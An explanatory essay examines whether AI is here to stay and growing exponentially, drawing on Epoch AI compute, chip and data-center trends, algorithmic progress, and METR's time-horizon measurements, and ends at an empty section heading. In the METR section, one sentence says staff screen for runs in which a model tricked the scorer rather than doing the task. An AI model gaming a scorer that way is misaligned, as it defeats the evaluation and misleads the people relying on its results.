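# Is AI here to stay, and is it growing exponentially?

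## What does it mean to say that AI is here to stay and growing exponentially?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that can do what usually takes human intelligence, such as learning, solving problems and making decisions. Most of the current debate concerns large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These programs learn patterns from enormous collections of writing, then take in text and produce text, computer code and other output. In speeches, news reports and research papers, people say both that AI is here to stay and that it is growing exponentially.

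Officials often say that AI is here to stay when they are arguing for action. Pluribus News' *Governors embrace AI to boost services, jobs, efficiency* carries the line "AI is here now, and it is here to stay" above an account of American governors putting money into the technology. In a National Governors Association collection of governors' remarks, the entry for Maryland describes the technology as "already here" and concludes that "the only question is whether we are going to be reactive or proactive". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, went further in July 2025, saying in remarks that PBS reported that trying to stop technology "is like ordering the tides to stop".

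People who agree on little else support the second claim, that AI is growing exponentially. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that the US Congress can take to pass a law. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) criticise economic growth and the way companies now develop AI. They too begin from the statement that "AI is advancing exponentially", and they fear that governments will plan for linear progress.

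If nobody can undo AI, the only thing left to discuss is how to adapt to it, and if it grows exponentially, there is little time to adapt. Greenhalgh, in *two things that bug me about arguments that generative AI is inevitable*, finds the "no going back" argument somewhat compelling but objects that people use it to skip the moral questions, as though a tool's existence settled whether anyone should use it. Greenhalgh also objects that the argument assumes people cannot change course.

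Either claim can also be true without the other. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay from March 2026, accepts that AI will not simply disappear but rejects the claim of exponential growth. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a Stanford study with the similar conclusion that AI has gone mainstream but the method of improving it by making everything bigger is hitting limits. The reverse is also possible, since a market can grow exponentially for years and then collapse.

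### How developers build, run and test a model

A model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers. Developers feed the model a passage of text, have it predict the next fragment of a word, compare the prediction with the real text and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of fragments, and the result is a file of numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process.

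Inference means running that file to get answers or work from it. Training is a large expense before the model is released, and inference adds a small one each time someone uses it. Anyone with a copy of the file and a suitable computer can run the model without knowing how to train one.

After the text-prediction stage, developers usually add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers rely largely on this method to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The extra work makes each answer more expensive. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* reports that the top-scoring entry in March 2026 on Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles, cost $8.08 per attempt (GPT-5.4 at its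 highest effort setting), compared with $0.28 for the earlier GPT-5.1 at medium effort. Some of the improvement in score may therefore come from spending more on each puzzle.

Such a collection is called a benchmark. Its tasks and scoring rule are fixed so that people can compare models with one another and over time. Many benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model gets right. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), warns that benchmarks are saturating, meaning that the best models, called frontier models, score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

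### Four senses of "here to stay"

"AI is here to stay" could mean any of the four claims in this table, which run from weakest to strongest.

| What is supposed to last | What would make the claim false |
|---|---|
| The knowledge of how to build AI | The loss of the papers, the code and the people who understand them |
| The models that already exist | The deletion of every copy of their parameters |
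| Widespread use | People and firms going back to working mostly without AI |
| The development of ever stronger models | Frontier models that stop improving, for whatever reason |

Knowledge of AI lasts with almost no effort once enough people have it. An existing model lasts as long as somebody keeps the file, and a great many people keep copies of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. For AI to stay in use, somebody also has to keep computers running and pay for the electricity, and customers have to keep finding the results worth the price. Developing stronger models requires all of that plus new chips, new money, researchers and legal permission, year after year.

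The claim about knowledge can therefore be true while the claim about development is false, as with aircraft. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts how the airspeed record climbed through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to build anything faster. Engineers still know how to make fast aircraft, and people fly more than ever. Flight is here to stay in three of the senses, even though its top speed has stopped increasing.

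The politicians quoted shift between these senses. "Already here" describes existing models and their use, and is hard to dispute. Sacks's comparison to tides is a separate claim about development. President Donald Trump made a similar claim the same month, saying "We can't stop it with politics, we can't stop it with foolish rules", as San José Spotlight reported. He had just called the industry a baby that the country must help to thrive, so his "can't" sounds more like "mustn't", and wanting development to continue is not evidence that nobody could stop it.

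Amodei's position shows how much these senses differ. In January 2026 he wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was untenable. On September 12 he called on AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's owner Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Asking for a slower pace makes sense only if people have at least some choice over the pace. It is less clear whether they could act on that choice, since Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that no single company can risk slowing down alone. Even after a successful slowdown, AI would still be here to stay in the weaker senses, because the knowledge, the models and most of the use would remain.

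### What is supposed to be growing

"AI is growing" has the same trouble, because it can refer to inputs, to abilities, or to use and revenue.

Inputs are the resources that go into AI, such as computing power, chips, electricity, money and researchers' time. They are the easiest to count. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. But more inputs don't necessarily produce better AI. A company that doubles its computing power and gets the same model has only become less efficient.

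Most people have AI's abilities in mind when they say it is growing, but ability has no natural unit, so every figure for its growth measures a stand-in. O'Neill and colleagues use the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete, which they find doubling every seven months, and conclude that AI systems are "becoming over three times more capable each year". The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion about capability is less secure. The underlying data measure a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a two-hour task need not demand twice the ability of a one-hour task. O'Neill and colleagues also leave open whether the trend holds for real-world work.

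Use and revenue come last in the chain, and they can diverge from the earlier stages and from each other. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of organizations had adopted AI, yet the study that Constantin covered found that AI "is not yet paying its way".

### Exponential, logistic and faster-than-exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in each equal period. If it starts at N₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it stands at

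N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

In exponential growth, the doubling time T is constant. A quantity that starts at 1 grows to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each doubling adds slightly more than all the earlier ones combined.

On ordinary graph paper this makes a curve that seems to lie flat and then shoot up, and where it seems to shoot up depends mostly on how the person drawing it chose the axes. A logarithmic plot avoids the illusion. Its vertical axis gives equal space to equal factors, so that the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula shows what happens:

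log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T.

That is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means the growth is not, or is no longer, exponential.

Logistic growth, the S-curve or sigmoid, has a ceiling K:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

r sets the speed, and t₀ is the inflection point, where the quantity N reaches half the ceiling K and stops accelerating. A common example is the total number of cases in an epidemic, which multiplies while nearly everybody is still healthy and levels off as fewer people are left to infect. The growth rate relative to the current size is r × (1 − N/K), so it is still at 99% of its initial value when N is 1% of the ceiling, and at 90% when N is 10%. This makes an S-curve hard to distinguish from an exponential using early data, and an observer who does not know K cannot tell how early in the curve the data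 are.

A benchmark score or adoption rate given as a percentage cannot exceed 100%, so an adoption rate of 88% cannot double even once. This ceiling is the main point of *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay that disputes several charts the management professor Ethan Mollick had offered as evidence of exponential improvement. One chart showed results on GDPval, a benchmark that compares models with human experts. Its curve had a doubling time of 237 days and stood at 87% on March 5, 2026, so it would have passed 100% around April 21.

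The essay is right about the scores, but a flattening score is weaker evidence about the ability behind it. A test score must level off even if the ability keeps improving, because it cannot exceed 100%. When a quantity N grows logistically toward a ceiling K, the ratio N/(K − N) grows exponentially. For a test, this is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model that improves from 80% to 89% goes from four right answers per wrong one to about eight, so the ratio doubles while the score rises by nine points.

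In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the curve bends upward on a logarithmic plot. The standard example is hyperbolic growth, N(t) = C/(t* − t), where C is a constant and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The formula reaches infinity at the finite date t*, so any real process that follows it must stop following it before then.

### From doubling times to yearly growth

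Reports on AI give growth as either a doubling time or a yearly factor. A doubling time of d months means 12/d doublings a year, so the yearly factor is 2^(12/d). A doubling time of seven months gives a yearly factor of 2^1.71, or about 3.3 (an increase of about 230%). A doubling time of 3.6 months, the recent figure from the evaluation organization METR for the length of software tasks that models can complete, gives 2^3.33, or about 10.

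| Doubling time | Factor per year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 1.02 | Savings at 2% interest |
| 24 months | 1.4 | Moore's law: transistors on a chip |
| 7 months | 3.3 | Task difficulty, in O'Neill and colleagues |
| 5 to 6 months | 4 to 5.3 | Training compute, in O'Neill and colleagues |
| 3.6 months | 10 | Task length, in METR's figure of November 2026 |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, and the difference compounds in long projections. O'Neill and colleagues project that AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years, which corresponds to a little over ten doublings of seven months each. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor over the same six years would be about a million. A drop from seven months to 3.6 does not establish faster-than-exponential growth, because it could be a single change from one steady rate to another.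 Establishing it would require a doubling time that kept shrinking.

The table includes the savings account to show that exponential growth can be slow. Money at 2% grows exponentially but takes 35 years to double. A printing press that turns out 10,000 sheets an hour is fast, but its total output grows in a straight line. Everyday usage blurs the distinction. In the Senate of Canada's *Need for Safe and Productive Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Canadian senator René Cormier spoke in April 2026 of "the exponential pace of AI's evolution" and worried that parts of the speech might be out of date by its end. This describes speed, so no doubling time could confirm or refute it. Amodei has used the word even more loosely, as a name for the course of AI progress. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential* takes its title from Amodei, and the phrase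 could easily be mistaken for a forecast of stagnation, but Amodei expected the "country of geniuses" within a few years.

An exponential claim also has to specify what the growth is measured against. In Amodei's essay, the scaling laws, which are regular relations between the computing power that goes into a model and how well it performs, predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". This describes growth relative to computing power, not time. Suppose computing power doubles every six months. If ability rises with the square root of computing power, ability doubles every twelve months. If each doubling of computing power adds a fixed amount of ability, ability rises linearly over time. If ability were literally exponential in computing power, it would grow faster than exponentially over time. Forecasting ability by date therefore requires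 measuring both how fast computing power is growing and how much ability each increase adds.

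## Which inputs to AI are growing exponentially, and how fast?

Researchers have measured computing power more closely than any other input to AI. Most of the measurements come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centers. The table gives its headline growth rates, most of them from its *Trends in AI* as of November 2026.

| Input | Factor per year (90% confidence interval) | Doubling time | Period |
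|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5 (4 to 6) | 5.2 months | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | Since 2024 |
| Largest data center, by computing power | 3.3 | 7 months | Since August 2024 |
| Largest data center, by electrical power | 2.3 | 10 months | Since mid-2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 (1.36 to 1.66) | 1.7 years | 2023 to 2025 |
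| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5 | 6.6 months | No period given |

Researchers usually estimate a growth rate by fitting a straight line to the data on a logarithmic plot. This gives a doubling time for any rising data, even if the growth isn't exponential, so it matters how long the data have stayed near the line. Training compute has stayed near it for about six years, while the data on the largest data center cover only about two.

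### Training compute

In 2024 Epoch AI fitted trends to the training compute of AI models released between 2010 and May 2024. For the ten largest models at any time, growth slowed around 2018 to a factor of about 4.2 a year. Training compute for language models grew faster at first because they started small. After they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds around mid-2020, growth settled at a factor of about 5 a year (90% interval 3.1 to 7.3). Epoch AI also tested whether faster-than-exponential growth fit the data better. It never did for the ten largest models, but Epoch AI could not rule out some acceleration for the wider set of notable models.

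The study then checked the trend by projecting forward from OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train in 2020. At 4 times a year, training compute would have reached 10²⁵ operations by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. At 5 times a year, it would have reached 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. Extending the projection to July 2025 gives between 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations. xAI released Grok 4 that month, and its training run, the largest Epoch AI lists, took about 5 × 10²⁶. So the trend held for five years, and judging by Grok 4, growth was closer to 4 times a year than to 5.

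Training compute is the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the training run, so their growth factors multiply. For models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of a run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Together these give 3.65, somewhat below the 4.17 that Epoch AI measured directly for total compute, because many models lack a figure for one of the three. For models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct measurement. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for about a quarter.

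*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The computing power of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing by a factor of 1.6. Multiplying 2.5 by the 1.53 for longer training runs gives 3.8, close to the annual growth in training compute. Run length is less likely to keep growing than the number of chips or their performance. It has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, but developers have economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months.

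### How researchers estimate undisclosed compute

Many developers do not publish how much compute they used. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its model database, describes several ways to infer it.

If the size of the model and of its training data are known, researchers can count the operations. For a typical language model the rule of thumb is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of text processed.

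Processing a fragment takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Otherwise, researchers can estimate training computation from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chip's top speed and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, usually 30 to 50%. OpenAI reported that training a 2020 image model took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip, which can perform 125 trillion operations per second. Assuming the chip reached 30% of that speed, this comes to about 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

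When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This works only if the models use compute about equally efficiently. A company that had found a much better training method would seem to have used more compute than it did.

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by confidence. The best should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, the next group within a factor of 10, and the most speculative, which include GPT-4, within a factor of about 31. Errors of this size have a limited effect on the estimated growth rate, because compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020 and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A shared error in the newest estimates would have a larger effect. Growth of 5 times a year multiplies compute by about 15,600 in six years. If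 the latest figures were all three times too high, the true rate would be about 4.2 times a year.

There is little recent data on closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. A table of training costs from Epoch AI contains only one model released after August 2024, Grok 4. The table's newest OpenAI model is GPT-4, from March 2023, its newest Google model is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, and it has none from Anthropic. The rate of 5 times a year is therefore much better established for 2020 to 2024 than for the two years since. Chip sales and data centers are a useful check for the recent period, because researchers can estimate them without knowing how any model was trained.

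### Chips and data centers

Sales of AI chips are still growing exponentially, but more slowly than at the start of the boom. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grew at about 6 times a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The sales figures are also estimates, because the companies do not disclose exact sales for most chips and periods (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*).

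If the supply of new chips grows 2.5 times a year, training runs can grow 5 times a year only if they last longer or use a growing share of the chips. The leading developers have been increasing their share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so their combined share can double only once or twice more.

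The computing capacity of the largest single data center has grown faster than chip sales. The record rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, at a Google site in Papillion, to about 760,000 by late May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus. Epoch AI put the growth at 3.3 times a year, based on only ten records. When it randomly varied the data to reflect its uncertainty about sizes and dates, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. By November 2026 the record holder was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, slightly above the fitted line. Epoch AI expects no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027, when it expects two much bigger ones to open and return the record to the trend. Because the record moves in jumps, a flat year is weak evidence that growth has ended.

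The ranking by electrical power is different. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI bases its data center estimates on satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

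The power record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, compared with every seven months for computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This implies that computing per watt grows about 1.4 times a year. Pilz and colleagues measured a similar gain of 1.34 times a year in the leading supercomputers, almost all of it from more efficient chips.

### Price, cost and Moore's law

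Epoch AI measured AI chips' performance per dollar by adding up the top speeds of all the chips sold in a quarter and dividing by the amount buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, but not smoothly. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years with one such switch can't establish a steady exponential, but a comparison over nine years gives the same average rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is also an average increase of 49% a year.

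Performance per dollar is growing only slightly faster than the 1.4 times a year of Moore's law. At 1.49 times a year, it grows about 11-fold in six years, while training compute, at 5 times a year, grows about 15,600-fold. Computing power for AI has grown faster than Moore's law mostly because companies have bought far more of it each year. Better chips explain only a small part of the increase.

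Growth in compute should equal growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar. Training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and performance per dollar by 1.49, so compute should grow by a factor of about 5.2 (3.5 × 1.49), close to the measured 5. This supports the figures only loosely, because the compute trend starts in 2020, the price trend starts in 2023, and Epoch AI gives no dates for the cost figure.

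In an earlier, lower estimate of cost growth, Epoch AI found that the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). Multiplying 2.4 by 1.49 gives only 3.6. In the institute's cost table, GPT-3 cost about $2 million and Grok 4 about $500 million in 2023 dollars. That is an increase by a factor of roughly 3 a year, which falls between the two estimates of cost growth.

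These costs cover only the run that produces the finished model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and other research. They found shares of about 12% at Z.ai and about 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. A developer could therefore stop enlarging its final runs while its use of computing power kept growing. Epoch AI reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold each year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

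### Algorithmic progress

Developers also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by redesigning the model, choosing better training data or changing the training procedure. This is called algorithmic progress. Researchers estimate it by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same performance. If a model needed 9 units of compute one year and an equally good one needed 3 units the next, algorithms improved by a factor of 3.

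For some years, the standard estimate came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted text, and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, but the 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to factors from 1.8 to 5.3. Epoch AI has used a similar figure of 3 times a year, with a range of 2 to 6.

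In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace these gains to particular inventions. They removed improvements one at a time from small models and added estimates from other research, but could account for less than a 100-fold gain, while the earlier work implied a gain of tens of thousands. Most of the missing progress appeared only at large scale. It came mainly from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which is used in today's language models and has an advantage that grows with the amount of compute. If, for example, an LSTM needs twice as much compute to match a transformer in a university laboratory's small run, it might need 50 times as much in a frontier developer's huge one.

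Some of the progress that seems to come from better ideas alone may therefore depend on computing power continuing to grow. Algorithmic progress also has no single rate, because the rate depends on the size of the models being compared. Epoch AI has more recently suggested that software efficiency may be improving by close to 10 times a year, though with substantial uncertainty.

Prices offer another way to estimate algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Some of that came from cheaper hardware. Dividing by 1.49, the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, leaves a factor of about 3.4 to 6.7, which still combines better algorithms with changes in the profit margins of the companies selling access to the models. Algorithmic progress probably rivals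 the growth in computing power, but the estimates vary too much to tell whether its rate is steady, rising or falling.

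## Are the abilities of AI systems growing exponentially?

Rapid growth in computing power and rapid improvements in algorithms do not determine how fast AI models improve, or what curve that improvement follows. Percentage scores on tests are a poor guide to the curve because they cannot exceed 100%, and because the way they rise depends on which tasks the designers included.

Suppose a model can do every programming task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that this length starts at one minute and doubles every year. On a test with ten tasks lasting 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 minutes, the model's score rises linearly, by 10 percentage points a year. On a test with ten tasks lasting 50, 100, 150 and so on up to 500 minutes, the same progress produces scores of zero in each of the first six years, then 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% in the next four.

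METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted as the time a skilled human needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. The time horizon has no maximum, so it can keep doubling for as long as METR can find longer tasks.

### Tasks, people and runs

METR published the method in March 2025 with 170 tasks and expanded the set to 228 in January 2026. The larger set has 66 very short software actions, some lasting only seconds, 157 longer tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five difficult problems from AI research. A typical task is to write a particular function or train a program to sort data into categories, and an automatic scorer checks whether the result passes. Each task must be one coherent piece of work.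 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that about four people typically attempt each task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate.

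These professionals start without background on the problem. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours, and expects someone who already knows the software to do the task faster.

The AI model gets the same instructions, along with software that lets it run commands and edit files, and works without help. METR usually repeats each task six to eight times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Staff also look for runs in which the model tricked the scorer instead of doing the task. METR does not count the time the model takes, which is typically several times less than a person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for only 20 minutes.

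### From pass rates to a horizon

For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the length of the task in human minutes, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t.

The left side is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the odds. The log-odds are 0 at p = 50%, where the odds are 1 to 1, and about 1.39 at p = 80%, where the odds are 4 to 1. On the right side, a is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. METR picks the a and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to tasks with many closely related tasks in the set.

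Setting the log-odds to 0 gives the 50% horizon, and setting them to 1.39 gives the 80% horizon:

t₅₀ = 2^(a/b) and t₈₀ = 2^((a − 1.39)/b).

A model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2^(4.2/0.6) = 2⁷ = 128 minutes and an 80% horizon of 2^(2.81/0.6), or about 26 minutes. The same formula gives its chance of success on tasks of any other length.

| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
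|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 65% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 35% |
| 16 hours | 15% |

These numbers resemble METR's original results for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes those results as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on b. With b = 0.6, the 50% horizon is about 5 times as long as the 80% horizon. If b stays constant, both horizons double at the same rate, so requiring more reliability makes the horizon much shorter but does not change how fast it grows. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. It does not report a 99% horizon, which would be about 38 seconds for the model in the example, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

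A model's 50% horizon is an average over tasks that it can do and tasks that it can't, so the model doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian saw the same pattern across the whole data set. If a model's repeated runs on a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

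### The estimates from 2025 to November 2026

The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to just under an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. METR estimated that it doubled about every seven months, and an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the larger set of tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14.

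The new tasks also made the trend steeper, because they lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214.

| Set of tasks | Models included | Doubling time (95% interval) | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6 |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 |
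| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 |
| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 |

METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 mostly because METR had changed the test. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so produce a slightly different trend. Evidence of real acceleration has to come from within one set of tasks. In both sets, the doubling time is shorter for models since 2024 than for models since 2023, so growth does appear to be accelerating, but the recent periods are short and contain few models.

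By early 2026 the best models failed so few of METR's tasks that it was very hard to locate their 50% point, the task length at which they succeed half the time. Locating it requires tasks that a model mostly fails as well as tasks it mostly passes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured human completion times, and METR had estimated the rest. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

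In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a time horizon doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than earlier ones, as well as more open-ended work. Models did less well on work that called for judgment.

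The figures of 12 hours in February and 27 in November can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because they come from different sets of tasks and the February figure was extremely uncertain. Comparing them would suggest little more than one doubling in nine months, far slower than the new rate of one every 3.6 months. The new rate, about 110 days per doubling, falls between the two that Time Horizon 1.1 gave, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. It supports the view that growth has been faster than the original estimate of one doubling every seven months, but it is not evidence that the doubling time has kept shrinking.

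Forecasts are another check. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. The longest horizon measured in November was 27 hours, slightly more than both numbers, although on harder tasks than Cotra had in mind.

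### How wrong could the horizons be?

An error in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people does not necessarily change the doubling time. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's time horizon would double, and the line on a logarithmic plot would move up without getting steeper. The doubling time changes only if the error is larger for new models than for old ones.

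*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much the trend depends on METR's figures for how long each task takes a human. METR treats each time as exact, even when it comes from one or two people or from an expert's guess. Carrying the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation changed the doubling times by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons were less stable. Accounting for the people who failed raised them by 28 to 47%, because a task that half the engineers fail is harder than it appears from the times of those who succeed. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 10 hours would really be about 4 hours or about 23.

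ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time. If they did, the recorded times for the hardest tasks are shorter than the engineers who did the easier tasks would have needed. Correcting those times would lengthen the horizons of the newest models most, so the true growth would be faster than METR measured.

Other errors also mainly affect the newest models. METR (2026) shows that Opus 4.6's horizon depends surprisingly heavily on very short tasks. The model occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. Such failures would be almost impossible under a steep curve, so the fitted curve was shallow and fell to 50% only at longer task lengths. When METR changed all those failures to successes, the curve became steeper and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly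 better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake by removing a term in its fitting procedure that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Using reasonable alternatives to the standard curve lowers recent horizons by up to 35%. Random errors in the human times probably inflate these horizons too, since the tasks that appear longest probably include some whose length METR overestimated. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would lower the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

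The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these, often a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out barely changes the 50% horizons of most models, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few AI research problems that Opus 4.6 solved and its predecessor often didn't. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR takes the result as a sign of how much a handful of tasks can affect an estimate.

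Even a large error in the latest horizon has a limited effect on the long trend. A doubling time of 131 days gives 8.4 doublings in three years. If the latest horizon were twice its true value, the correct figure would be 7.4 doublings, or one about every 149 days. The same error in a one-year trend would lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to about 204. The claim that horizons have grown exponentially is therefore much more secure than any claim about how fast they have grown in the past year.

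### When equal multiples are not equal steps

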